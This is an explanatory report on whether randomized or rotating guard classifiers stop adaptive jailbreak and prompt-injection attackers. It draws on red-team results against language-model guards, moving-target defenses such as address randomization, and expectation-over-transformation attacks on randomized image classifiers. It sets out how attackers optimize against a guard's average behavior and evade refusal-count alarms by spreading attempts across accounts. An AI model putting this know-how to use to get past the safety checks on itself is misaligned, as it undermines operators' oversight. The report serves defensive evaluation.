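# Randomized and Rotating Guards for Language Models: Does a Moving Target Stop Adaptive Attackers?

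## What is a randomized guard, and what is it meant to prevent?

Developers train language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, but people keep finding wordings, called jailbreaks, that get past this training. Many operators therefore add a separate check called a guard. A guard is a classifier, or a second language model working from written instructions, that decides whether to block a request or an answer.

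A guard normally runs in one fixed configuration, which consists of its model, its prompt and the score threshold at which it blocks. The operator of a randomized guard keeps a pool of configurations and randomly draws one to screen each request, user or period of time. Under rotation, the operator replaces the active configuration over time, either on a schedule or after an incident. Both practices borrow from moving-target defense in computer security, where operators keep changing a system so that what an attacker learns about it goes out of date. Both are meant to stop someone who has studied a guard closely from building an attack that works every time.

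### How a guard reaches a decision

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-copied design from Meta, is a small language model fine-tuned on examples from a set of 13,997 labeled requests and answers. Each time the guard runs, its prompt contains a numbered list of forbidden categories, an instruction to assess either the user's message or the model's, the conversation, and the format for the verdict. The guard first outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and if the verdict is "unsafe", it then gives the category. Changing a few words of the instruction switches it from checking requests to checking answers.

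Where a guard sits affects what it can catch. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) call a guard in front of the main model a pre-filter and one behind it a post-filter. An operator can run both, but each then checks only half of the exchange, and some answers look harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic replaced such a pair with one guard that scores the answer, as the model writes it, together with the request. They then invited testers to attack both versions, and counted a break as "high-risk" if it gave detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 high-risk breaks in 695,000 queries against the pair and 2 in 226,000 against the joint guard. The joint guard's rate was roughly half the pair's, but it is imprecise because it rests on only two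 breaks.

Behind the verdict lies a number. Before a language model picks its next word it assigns every candidate a raw score, $z$. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, follow earlier work in turning the raw scores of the two verdict words into a probability that the text $x$ is unsafe:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}}(x)=\frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}(x)}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}(x)}+e^{z_{\text{safe}}(x)}}$$

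The guard blocks $x$ if $p_{\text{unsafe}}(x)\ge t$, where $t$ is the threshold. Raw scores of 1 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe" give $p_{\text{unsafe}}(x)\approx 0.27$, so a guard with a threshold of 0.2 blocks the text and a guard with a threshold of 0.5 lets it through. Many developers leave $t$ at 0.5, which is often a poor choice. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, found that two widely used guards did best with a threshold near 0.1 and got worse as it rose.

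Lowering a guard's threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. The share of harmless requests that a guard blocks is its false positive rate, and commercial operators keep it very small because nearly all of their traffic is harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for its successor. Some of the refused conversations were presumably harmful, so these figures are upper bounds on the false positive rate.

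The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach their goal in a test. It depends heavily on which attacks the testers try, which depends on what they assume an attacker knows.

### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can only send inputs and see the outputs. NIST places a range of gray-box attacks between the two, in which the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters.

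The feedback an attacker receives also matters. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish black-box attackers who receive the model's scores from those who receive only its final output. They tested four ready-made guards against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model processes for someone else), using an automated search that received the guard's confidence score as feedback. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three guards and 71% of the time against the fourth. Someone using a public chat product typically gets an answer or a refusal but no score. An attacker can still learn from a refusal, reword the prompt and try again.

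An adaptive attacker knows how a defense works and designs the attack against it. Tests that leave out such attackers make defenses look stronger than they are. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a set of defenses on one small model, first with fixed attack templates and then with attacks that were revised after each result. The highest attack success rate against each defense, averaged across defenses, rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. Nasr and colleagues put far more effort into their attacks and got past 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses.

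Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have held that a cipher should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply this rule to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They set two conditions for anything a defender keeps secret: it must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. They write that randomness the system draws afresh for each input qualifies, as long as the attacker knows the distribution it comes from.

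For a guard, this means assuming that the attacker knows every model, threshold and prompt in the pool and the probability of drawing each. Only the result of the draw is secret. Many defense papers assume that the attacker knows much less. *MINE* (2026), which proposes a defense against prompt injection, assumes that the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters, which a single leak could expose permanently. Nasr and colleagues tested how much such secrecy helps MELON, a defense that relies on a hidden dummy prompt. Their search beat it 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defense and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

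*AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a defense that rewrites prompts according to a rule. It calls attackers "defense-aware" if they know that a rule is in force but not which one, and "rule-aware" if they know the rule. The paper claims no robustness against rule-aware attackers, and its experiments cover only attackers unaware of any defense. If the defense uses a single fixed rule, a defense-aware attacker becomes rule-aware as soon as somebody leaks it. Randomization is meant to keep attackers from ever knowing which rule is in force, even if they have the full list of rules.

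### Why a fixed guard is worth attacking

A guard with no randomness gives the same text the same score, and so the same decision, every time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that a deterministic classifier either always or never classifies a given input correctly across repeated trials.

The attacker therefore has to find a jailbreak only once and can then reuse it without further searching. In Anthropic's tests of the older pair of guards, testers found four jailbreaks that drew answers to all eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, after a self-reported average of 27 hours of work. Against the joint guard they found one, which took 100 hours. Researchers call a jailbreak universal if it works on most of the forbidden questions in a field, and a universal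 jailbreak can be reused on questions its inventor never tried. Other people can use it too, and Nasr and colleagues note that successful attacks commonly appear on social media.

Researchers working on image classifiers had the same worry. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019) describes randomization as a way to avoid "the reproducible and repeatable use of parameters of the trained system".

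Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, so the same request can produce a different answer on each attempt. Even a fixed guard that screens answers can therefore block one attempt and allow another. The argument about repetition holds best for guards that screen requests.

### What can vary, and when

An operator can vary a guard by sending each message to one of several models, changing the threshold for flagging one, or keeping the model and changing its prompt. The prompt is easy to vary in a guard like Llama Guard, which takes its policy as part of its input, so new wording needs no retraining.

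Randomizing the threshold has little effect on some guards. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons before its verdict were at zero or one, so a random threshold between them would change almost no decisions. A threshold also does not carry over from one model to another. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) studies a program that is not a safety guard but similarly uses a threshold, in this case to decide when to offer a user a hint. Across six candidate models, the threshold that produced 2% false alarms differed by more than a factor of three. Even updating a single model can make its threshold unsuitable. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a guard as damaged when an update to the underlying model at least doubles its false positives or cuts them to half or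 less. Each model in a pool therefore needs its own threshold, so in this report a configuration always means a model, threshold and prompt together.

The other choice is when to draw.

| When the draw happens | Everyday parallel | What the attacker meets on sending the same text again |
|---|---|---|
| For each request | An airport picks passengers at random for an extra search | A new draw, so the decision can change |
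| For each account | Pupils in an exam room get different versions of the paper and keep them | The same decision on this account, possibly another one on a friend's |
| For each period | A building changes its door code every month | The same decision until the next change |

A sticky draw gives an account the same configuration each time it returns. An operator can also tie the draw to the text, so that the same request always meets the same configuration. Stickiness stops an attacker from getting a new draw by simply resending a request, but it makes it harder to meet the condition that Carlini and colleagues set for secrets, because an attacker who stays on one account has time to work out which configuration it has.

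Whatever the timing, one number describes how a text fares against the pool. Suppose the operator draws configuration $i$ with probability $w_i$, and let $b_i(x)$ be 1 if configuration $i$ blocks the harmful request $x$ and 0 if it does not. The pass probability of $x$ is

$$P(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(1-b_i(x)\bigr).$$

Ding and colleagues give thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, on a scale from 0 to 100, for strict, moderate and loose moderation. They intend an operator to choose one threshold, but suppose a guard instead picked among the three at random with equal odds. A request with a score of 30 would be blocked only at the threshold of 20, so it would pass with probability 2/3. A request with a score of 15 would always pass. The same calculation applies to harmless requests, so the guard's false positive rate is the average of the rates at each threshold, weighted by the odds of picking it.

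### Acting on one draw, voting over many, replacing over time

Papers use "randomized" for quite different mechanisms. In the version above, the guard picks one configuration at random and acts on that configuration's decision alone.

Voting uses randomness to make the answer more stable. The best-known case is randomized smoothing, in which a program makes many noisy copies of an image, classifies each, and returns the majority verdict. A vote over many copies rarely changes from one run to the next, so the attacker faces little uncertainty. Lucas and colleagues compared the original random version with one that used the same noise on every run. The two were equally robust with about five or more copies, and the original design used 100. They concluded that the protection came from combining many classifications, so evidence that voting helps is only weak evidence that unpredictability helps.

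A defense can change its configuration over time without using randomness. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes moving-target defense for language models as periodic changes to parameters or to the environment the model runs in. The system in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) starts with an empty list of safety rules and adds to it as it processes jailbreak attempts, while the underlying model stays the same. Any benefit comes from the rules added since the attacker last tested the system, and would remain even if the attacker could predict every change.

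### Two predictions

Advocates of a guard that acts on one randomly drawn configuration predict that an attack tuned to one configuration would often meet another. The attack would then fail part of the time, the feedback that guides the attacker's search would become noisy, and a jailbreak that worked for its inventor might not work for the next person. Lucas and colleagues quote designers of randomized image classifiers who expected much the same.

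Critics predict that an attacker who knows the pool will not guess the draw but will search for a text with a high $P(x)$ by optimizing against the guard's average behavior, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The two sides disagree about whether a single text can get past most of the configurations in a pool, and the answer differs from pool to pool. If such a text exists and an attacker can find it with reasonable effort, the draw protects very little. If every harmful text that gets past one configuration is blocked by several others, the attacker is left with a low pass probability and the option of trying again.

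## What did moving-target defense achieve in software and networks?

*Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) traces moving-target defense to the 1970s, when developers began running several independently written versions of one program so that a single mistake would not bring all of them down. The name caught on around 2009, when the US government sought to take away the attacker's advantage. Its National Cyber Leap Year, launched in October 2008, collected 238 proposals through NITRD, the program that coordinates federal research on computing. Officials distilled five "new games" from the proposals, including moving-target defense, which had the slogan "Attacks only work once if at all".

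NITRD's *National Cyber Leap Year Program Development Framework* argues for moving-target defense on the grounds that computer systems stay much the same for years. Attackers can therefore study them at leisure and spread the effort of developing an attack over many uses. If systems changed unpredictably, attackers would have to start again for every break-in. People who worry about fixed guards have the same concern about reusable jailbreaks.

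Federal funding followed quickly. NITRD's *Report on Implementing the Federal Cybersecurity Research and Development Strategy* (2014) lists programs at the defense research agency DARPA (from June 2010), its intelligence counterpart IARPA (from September 2010) and the Air Force Research Laboratory (from fiscal year 2011). DARPA's program paid for a compiler that turns one program into many versions that behave alike in normal use but do not share weaknesses. In the same period, Sushil Jajodia and four co-editors collected the early academic work in *Moving Target Defense* (2011).

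Evidence for moving-target defense came slowly. NITRD's *Cybersecurity Game-Change Research & Development Recommendations* (2010) made moving targets one of three research themes, but its list of unsolved problems included how much randomness a system needs and how often it should move. In July 2013, the Army Research Office was only starting a five-year project to work out the scientific foundations.

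Researchers describe a moving-target defense by what moves, how it moves and when. NITRD's *National Cyber Leap Year Summit 2009 Co-Chairs' Report* (2009) uses a simpler pair, a "space to move" and a "mechanism to move". For a guard, the space is the pool of configurations, and the mechanism is the draw or rotation that selects among them. The report also warns that identical copies do not make a space, because they all share the same weaknesses. *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019) adds that the mechanism must be random, since a patient attacker will eventually predict any fixed pattern.

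### Hiding addresses in memory

Address-space layout randomization is the best-known moving-target defense. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, a chapter in the Jajodia volume, call it the most successful and widely deployed technique of this kind. By then, Windows, Mac OS X and Linux all included some form of it.

Address space layout randomization protects programs against a common kind of memory error. A program stores incoming data in a fixed-size block of memory. If it doesn't check the input's length, a long input spills into neighboring memory, where the program keeps the address of the code to run after its current task. An attacker who overwrites that address can redirect the program. Many systems refuse to run code that arrives as data, so attackers often redirect the program to useful code it has already loaded, such as the standard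 library on a Unix system. To do this, they must know where the library sits in memory, which they can learn from their own copy of the software if the location isn't randomized.

With randomization, the operating system picks a random offset when the program starts and shifts the library and other parts of memory by that amount. It corrects the program's own references to match, so ordinary users notice nothing. An attacker who relies on the old address sends the program to the wrong place, which usually crashes it.

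How much this helps depends on the number of possible offsets. On a 32-bit computer, PaX, a set of security patches for Linux, could vary only 16 bits of a library's address, which gave 65,536 equally likely positions. Twelve of the other bits locate a byte within a page of memory, and they stayed fixed because pages can only be moved whole. PaX also kept the top four bits fixed so that programs could still reserve large blocks of memory.

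### What redrawing does to the guessing

Suppose there are $N$ equally likely layouts and the attacker can only guess. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker crosses off each wrong guess and never repeats it. The right guess is then equally likely to come first, last or anywhere between, and the expected number of guesses is

$$E_{\text{fixed}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}t=\frac{N+1}{2}\approx\frac{N}{2}.$$

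If the system draws a new layout after every guess, crossing off wrong guesses is pointless. Each guess succeeds with probability $1/N$ whatever came before, so

$$E_{\text{redrawn}}=\frac{1}{1/N}=N.$$

Redrawing the layout after every guess only doubles the attacker's expected work. With 16 bits of randomness, the expected number of guesses rises from about 32,768 to 65,536. The attacker also loses the guarantee of finishing, since 65,536 guesses are certain to succeed against a fixed layout but have only about a 63% chance against one that keeps changing. After 32,768 guesses, the chance is 50% against the fixed layout and 39% against the changing one.

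Shacham, Page and colleagues derived these expectations in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004) and then attacked a real server. They added a memory error, modeled on one in an Oracle product, to the Apache web server and protected the server with PaX. A wrong guess crashed one of Apache's worker processes, and Apache replaced it with another that had the same layout, so the secret stayed fixed. Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, with a range of 29 to 810 seconds.

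A contributor to Dailydave, a security mailing list, objected that the attack's timing depended on Apache accepting 150 connections at once, which other server programs would not do. Shacham and colleagues had used Apache's default setting, but the objection is fair for other software. The number of connections affects how long the attack takes but not how many guesses it needs.

Increasing the number of possible layouts helps far more than redrawing the layout more often. Shacham and colleagues estimated that a 64-bit computer would have at least 40 bits to randomize. At their experiment's rate of roughly 150 guesses a second, finding a fixed 40-bit secret would take more than a century on average. Redrawing a 16-bit secret after every guess would have delayed the attack on the Apache server by only about three and a half minutes. The one use they saw for frequent redrawing was to limit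 the damage when the layout leaks by some route other than guessing.

### Changing addresses on a network

Intruders usually begin by scanning a range of network addresses to learn which machines answer and what software they run. Address hopping is meant to make that information useless before they can act on it. The defender gives each machine a temporary address from a large range, and a lookup service tells legitimate users each machine's current address. After a short interval, the defender assigns new addresses and updates the service. An intruder working from an old scan then reaches an empty address or the wrong machine.

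The Air Force Research Laboratory built such a system, ARCSYNE, and other agencies began pilot projects with it. A follow-up project that started in late 2012 aimed for at least ten address changes a second on a connection of nearly 10 gigabits per second. These engineering goals don't measure how many attacks the system would stop.

The weak spot of a network that changes its addresses is the lookup service. Collins's *A Cost-Based Mechanism for Evaluating the Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* models such networks as labels and machines connected by lookup protocols such as DNS, which turns names into addresses. A private network can refuse lookups from strangers, but a public website has to give its current address to anyone who asks, so hopping does little to hide it.

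Specialists were similarly unenthusiastic. Cho and colleagues describe a survey in which 120 cyber-defense experts judged 39 moving-target techniques by cost and effectiveness. The experts rated randomizing memory layouts or a program's instruction set highest and randomizing the network lowest. The survey is weak evidence about actual break-ins because it collected judgments instead of running attacks and measured effectiveness only by the extra work for the attacker. Anderson and Mitchell built two mathematical models of moving-target defense in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, and in both models some settings made the protected system less secure.

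### Which attacks survive a redraw

Evans and colleagues asked what an already randomized system gains if it keeps drawing new secrets while it runs. They sorted attacks by how they get past the randomization.

| Attack | How it gets past the randomization | What redrawing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Uses something that the randomization never changes | Nothing |
| Deputy | Gets the program itself to apply the secret change to the attacker's input | Nothing |
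| Brute force and entropy reduction | Guesses repeatedly, or uses one attack that works for many layouts | At most doubles the expected time |
| Probing | Makes the system leak the secret, then uses it | Helps if the redraw comes between the leak and the attack |
| Incremental | Works out the secret piece by piece | Can help a great deal |

In practice, attackers commonly bypassed the randomization because it was often incomplete. One version of Mac OS X moved the libraries but left the program's own code and working memory in place, so attackers could target those however often the libraries moved.

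When a probe leaks information, software can automatically build an attack from it, so the defender has to re-randomize within about two round trips between the attacker's computer and the server. Evans and colleagues thought this would add too much overhead for most services.

Redrawing a secret can greatly strengthen a system against incremental attacks, but only if the redraws are very frequent. Suppose the secret is four bytes long and the attacker can test one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker can find a fixed secret in at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes, although there are about 4.3 billion possible secrets. If the system redraws the secret after every four probes, the attacker must guess all four bytes correctly on the first try, which has a one in 4.3 billion chance per attempt. In calculations by Evans and colleagues, redrawing after every hundredth probe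 instead of every fourth raised the attacker's chances by six orders of magnitude. With a redraw only every 50 or 100 probes, the chance of success still climbed past 90% as the probing continued, and they judged the defense ineffective at that rate. Fast redraws were feasible, though. In earlier work, they had changed the secret keys of a randomized instruction set every 100 milliseconds, which increased running time by 14% on average.

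### Does the comparison with guards hold?

A wrong guess about memory normally crashes a program, and crashes are unusual enough to serve as an alarm. The designers of PaX recommended pairing randomization with a monitor that reacts to crashes. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would work. If the monitor shuts the server down, an attacker can easily take it offline by causing crashes. If the monitor acts only after ten crashes a minute, an attacker can make nine guesses a minute and would find a 16-bit secret in about two and a half days. Blocking the source of the guesses fails against an attacker who controls thousands of machines.

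Refusals by a guard are an even weaker alarm, because a refusal crashes nothing and delays the sender by only a few seconds, and harmless users trigger refusals too. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic reported for its newer guard, a service handling a million requests a day would refuse about 500 on an ordinary day. An operator can still count refusals by account and act on the total, but an attacker can get around this by spreading attempts over many accounts, just as a network of hijacked computers gets around a block on one source.

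A guess at a memory address is also simply right or wrong, and a close guess is worth no more than a distant one, whereas someone rewording a jailbreak can often improve it gradually by keeping the changes that seem to help. That looks like an incremental attack, the kind that redrawing works best against, and it is the older field's strongest support for randomized guards. The likeness is imperfect, though. A new random key is unrelated to the old one, so every byte the attacker has learned becomes useless. Two guards that learned from similar examples of harmful text have a good deal in common, so a rewording that lowers one guard's score may well lower the other's.

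A pool of guards also has far fewer options than the software defenses. Shacham and colleagues beat a 16-bit secret, which has 65,536 possible values, in minutes, while a pool of eight guards has only eight options, or three bits. Even if the attacker had to find a separate wording for each of four guards, and each wording got past only one of them, it would take an average of 2.5 attempts if the same guard stayed in place across requests and four if a new guard were drawn for each request.

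An operator can make the pool look bigger by combining settings. Four models, five thresholds and ten prompts give 200 configurations. Evans and colleagues found that stacking defenses this way multiplies the difficulty only if the attacker must break all of them at once and cannot test them separately. The multiplication is doubtful for guards, because a text that passes at the strictest of the five thresholds also passes at the other four.

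Of the assumptions behind moving-target defense, the one that fits guards worst is that an attack needs the exact secret. Even against memory randomization, attackers could relax this requirement by putting harmless filler instructions in front of their code, so that a jump to any point in the filler would run on into the code. Evans and colleagues calculate that 127 bytes of filler make about 128 addresses equally good, which removes up to seven bits of uncertainty. In a space of 65,536 positions, that would leave the equivalent of 512. If an attack works for $m$ of the $N$ layouts, each attempt against a fresh draw succeeds with probability $m/N$, and the expected number of attempts falls from $N$ to $N/m$. For a guard that draws its configurations with equal odds, $m/N$ is the probability that an attack gets past it, and nothing in the design of a guard keeps $m$ small. Redrawing does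 not help against a wording that gets past every configuration in the pool, which is a case of circumvention.

Designers of memory defenses can rule this out by construction. Evans and colleagues describe a system that runs two copies of a program side by side and sends every input to both. All addresses in one copy begin with a 0 and all addresses in the other begin with a 1, so an attack that injects an address must fail in at least one copy. The monitor treats any difference between the copies as a sign of attack. This defense needs no secret or randomness, only two copies that share no weakness of that type, but it has to process each request twice. Nobody knows how to divide harmful requests between two guards this cleanly. Two copies of a program should also treat every legitimate input alike, whereas guards disagree about harmless requests, so a disagreement between guards would be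 much weaker evidence of an attack.

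## How did attackers average out the randomness in image defenses?

The closest precedent for a randomized guard comes from image recognition. Around 2017, researchers began adding randomness to image classifiers to make them harder to fool. Within about a year, other researchers beat these defenses by attacking the average over the random draws.

An image classifier turns an image's pixel brightness values into a probability for each label, such as "turtle" or "rifle". Someone with a copy of the classifier can compute its gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much the classifier's error would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. A gradient attack moves every pixel a little in whichever direction raises the error, recomputes the gradient for the new image, and repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. The attacker limits the total change so that a person still sees the same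 picture. A common limit is 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. Researchers call the result an adversarial image. They judge a defense by its accuracy under attack, the share of adversarial images that the classifier still labels correctly, which is usually close to zero without a defense.

### Resizing and padding at random

Images produced by gradient attacks can stop fooling a classifier after small changes. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked a standard classifier, Inception-v3, until it labeled only 2.6% of the adversarial images correctly. When they enlarged the same images from 330 by 330 pixels to 331 by 331, it labeled 97.8% correctly. The attack had fitted its changes so closely to the exact pixel layout that a tiny resize made them ineffective.

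Their defense makes such a shift at random for every image. It resizes a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position on a black background of 331 by 331 pixels. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The classifier needs no retraining, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell by only 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points, depending on the network. Xie and colleagues combined the defense with adversarial training, which means training the classifier on adversarial images, and entered the combination in a 2017 competition. It came second among 107 entries, while adversarial training alone ranked 56th.

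Xie and colleagues tested the defense against an attacker who knew about the random patterns but not which one the defense would draw. In their strongest test, the attacker chose 21 patterns and looked for image changes that would fool the classifier under all of them. Inception-v3 still labeled 62.9% of the images correctly under a strong attack with many steps, and 32.8% under a one-step attack that allowed larger changes. Xie and colleagues agreed that considering every pattern would work better for the attacker, but dismissed this as "computationally impossible" and thought the search "may not even converge".

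### Attacking the average

An attacker cannot compute the gradient for the pattern that the defense will use, because the defense has not drawn it yet. The attacker can instead draw a pattern and follow its gradient, but that gradient is right only for that pattern. Suppose that brightening a certain pixel helps the attacker under 60% of the patterns and hurts by the same amount under the other 40%. An attacker who uses one draw per step moves the pixel the wrong way 40% of the time, and the next step may undo the last. A majority vote over 11 draws reduces that error rate to about 25%, and a vote over 101 draws reduces it to about 2%.

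*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) developed expectation over transformation (EOT) for a related problem, making physical objects that fool a classifier through a camera even though the angle, distance and lighting change from one photo to the next. EOT optimizes the image against the whole range of conditions at once.

Let $t$ be one random transformation of the image, let $w_i$ be the probability of drawing the transformation $t_i$, and let $f(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label the attacker wants. Leaving aside a penalty for visible changes, EOT looks for an image that maximizes

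$$F(x)=\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[f(t(x))\bigr]=\sum_i w_i\,f(t_i(x)).$$

The output $f(t(x))$ varies from draw to draw, but $F(x)$ does not. It is an ordinary fixed function of the image, so an attacker can climb it step by step like any other. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so

$$\nabla F(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nabla f(t_i(x))=\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[\nabla f(t(x))\bigr].$$

In words, the gradient of the expected output equals the expected gradient. The attacker does not need to compute all 12,528 terms, because the average over $k$ random draws is a good estimate:

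$$\nabla F(x)\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla f(t_j(x)).$$

This estimate is correct on average for any $k$, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so four times as many draws halve the error. No single estimate has to be very accurate, because the attacker makes new draws at every step. An attack with 1,000 steps and ten draws per step samples 10,000 patterns.

Athalye and colleagues tried this on 1,000 images, using random rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness changes and noise. They tested each finished image under 1,000 new random transformations, and on average the classifier gave it the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and took 100 photos of it from different viewpoints. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 photos and a turtle in two.

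In the same experiments, attackers generally had to change the image more when the defense used a wider range of transformations. A defense with enough randomness might therefore force changes large enough for a person to notice.

### The 2018 attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied the method to defenses in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defenses' designers claimed that they resisted attackers with full knowledge. As in section 1, the attacker knew everything except the individual random draws. Seven of the nine defenses owed their apparent strength to missing or misleading gradients, and the new attacks beat six of those completely and one partially. Three of the beaten defenses drew something at random for each image.

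Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some units in each layer of the classifier, with odds that depend on how strongly each unit responds, and scales up the rest to compensate. Its designers had tested it only with attacks that took a single step along the gradient from a single random draw. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner added up the gradients from ten draws at every step. They also had to fix a numerical problem, because the defense divided by numbers close to zero, which made some gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, then fell to 9% at a distortion limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

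A defense by Guo and others transformed each image before classifying it, for example by rebuilding it from patches of clean images. Its designers credited much of its strength to the attacker's lack of access to the random choices. Some of the transformations had no usable gradient, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner combined EOT with a second technique. It runs the real transformation forward but uses a similar, smooth function to compute the gradient. Under this attack, the accuracy of the strongest version of the defense fell from over 60% to 0%. Athalye and his colleagues noted that the defense might hold up better against an attacker who did not know exactly how the patching worked.

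The attackers applied EOT directly to random resizing and padding. Inception-v3's accuracy fell to 0.0%, from 32.8% in the designers' strongest test, and the model gave every image the wrong label the attackers had chosen. The allowed change was about 8 brightness levels, compared with 10 in the designers' test. The attack that Xie and colleagues had called impossible only had to keep sampling new patterns, not process every one. Xie and colleagues' own attack had reused the same 21 patterns and found changes that worked mainly on those.

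In the designers' tests, a one-step attack did more damage than attacks with many steps, although more steps should help when the gradients are right. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list this among the symptoms of misleading gradients. The comparison is not exact, because the one-step attack was also allowed to change the image more.

### Wrong ten times out of ten

A randomized classifier may mislabel an image on one run and label it correctly on the next, so a tester has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran the defense ten times on the same adversarial image and counted the attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong every time.

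If an adversarial image fools the classifier with probability $p$ on each draw, it passes this test with probability $p^{10}$. An image that works on half of the draws passes about once in a thousand tests, and one that works on 90% of them passes 35% of the time. An image needs $p\approx 0.93$ to have an even chance of passing. A high success rate on this test therefore means that the images fool the classifier under nearly every pattern. For a guard, the equivalent result would be a pass probability $P(x)$ close to 1.

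The attack on resizing and padding reached 100% success under this rule. With 1,000 test images, that is about 10,000 classifications in which the defense's randomness never restored the correct label. Stochastic activation pruning did slightly better. Its accuracy was 0% by the ordinary count but higher under the strict rule, though still below 10%, because some adversarial images failed to fool the model on an occasional draw.

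The strict rule guards against overrating an attack, and it suits cases where the attacker has one chance. But it understates the danger when an attacker can resend a jailbreak, because then one success in ten tries is enough.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Some defenders responded by adding much more randomness. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) proposed combining many individually weak transformations into one defense, called BaRT. For each image, BaRT randomly picks up to ten of 25 transformations, such as swirling the image, adding noise, compressing it and changing its colors, and applies them with random settings. NVIDIA's blog post about the work, *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, explains that an attacker could beat each transformation on its own. The designers hoped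 that no single change an attacker made to an image would survive every possible combination.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 categories, a classifier with BaRT got 36% of adversarial images right when it used ten transformations. An adversarially trained classifier got 1.5%, hence the headline claim of a 24-fold improvement. BaRT also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 76% to 65%. BaRT's designers tested it with an EOT attack that averaged 40 draws per step. They found that with ten transformations, successive steps of the attack pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and they took this as evidence that no successful change existed for the attack to find.

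However, a noisy gradient estimate would produce the same symptom. If 40 draws are too few to estimate the average accurately, successive steps will keep changing direction even when a good direction exists. The designers' test could not show whether the defense had no weakness or the attack was too imprecise to find one.

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) tested BaRT again with better attacks. BaRT's designers could not release their code, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense with the designers' help on the details. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. Because Imagenette is smaller, their percentages are not comparable with the original ones.

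The first problem Sitawarin and colleagues found was in how BaRT's designers had computed gradients. Some of BaRT's transformations have no useful gradient, so the designers had trained small neural networks to imitate them and used the gradients of the imitations instead. The imitations were poor because each output pixel depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while cropping and enlarging an image can move pixels much further. An attack using the imitations left the rebuilt BaRT with 52.3% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 36.5% when Sitawarin and colleagues passed the gradient straight through the transformations, as if they did nothing, and to 25.2% when they used exact gradients wherever those existed.

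They then built the strongest defense they could of this kind, to rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause of BaRT's weakness. They kept only transformations with proper gradients and ran an automated search for the most robust settings. The defense averaged its predictions over several randomly transformed copies of each image, so it was a voting defense in the sense of section 1. Plain EOT had little effect on it on Imagenette, but a stronger attack broke it.

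| Classifier and attack | Accuracy on Imagenette | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized defense, no attack | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| Randomized defense, plain EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Randomized defense, improved attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |
| Adversarially trained classifier without randomness, under attack | 37.1% | 45.3% |

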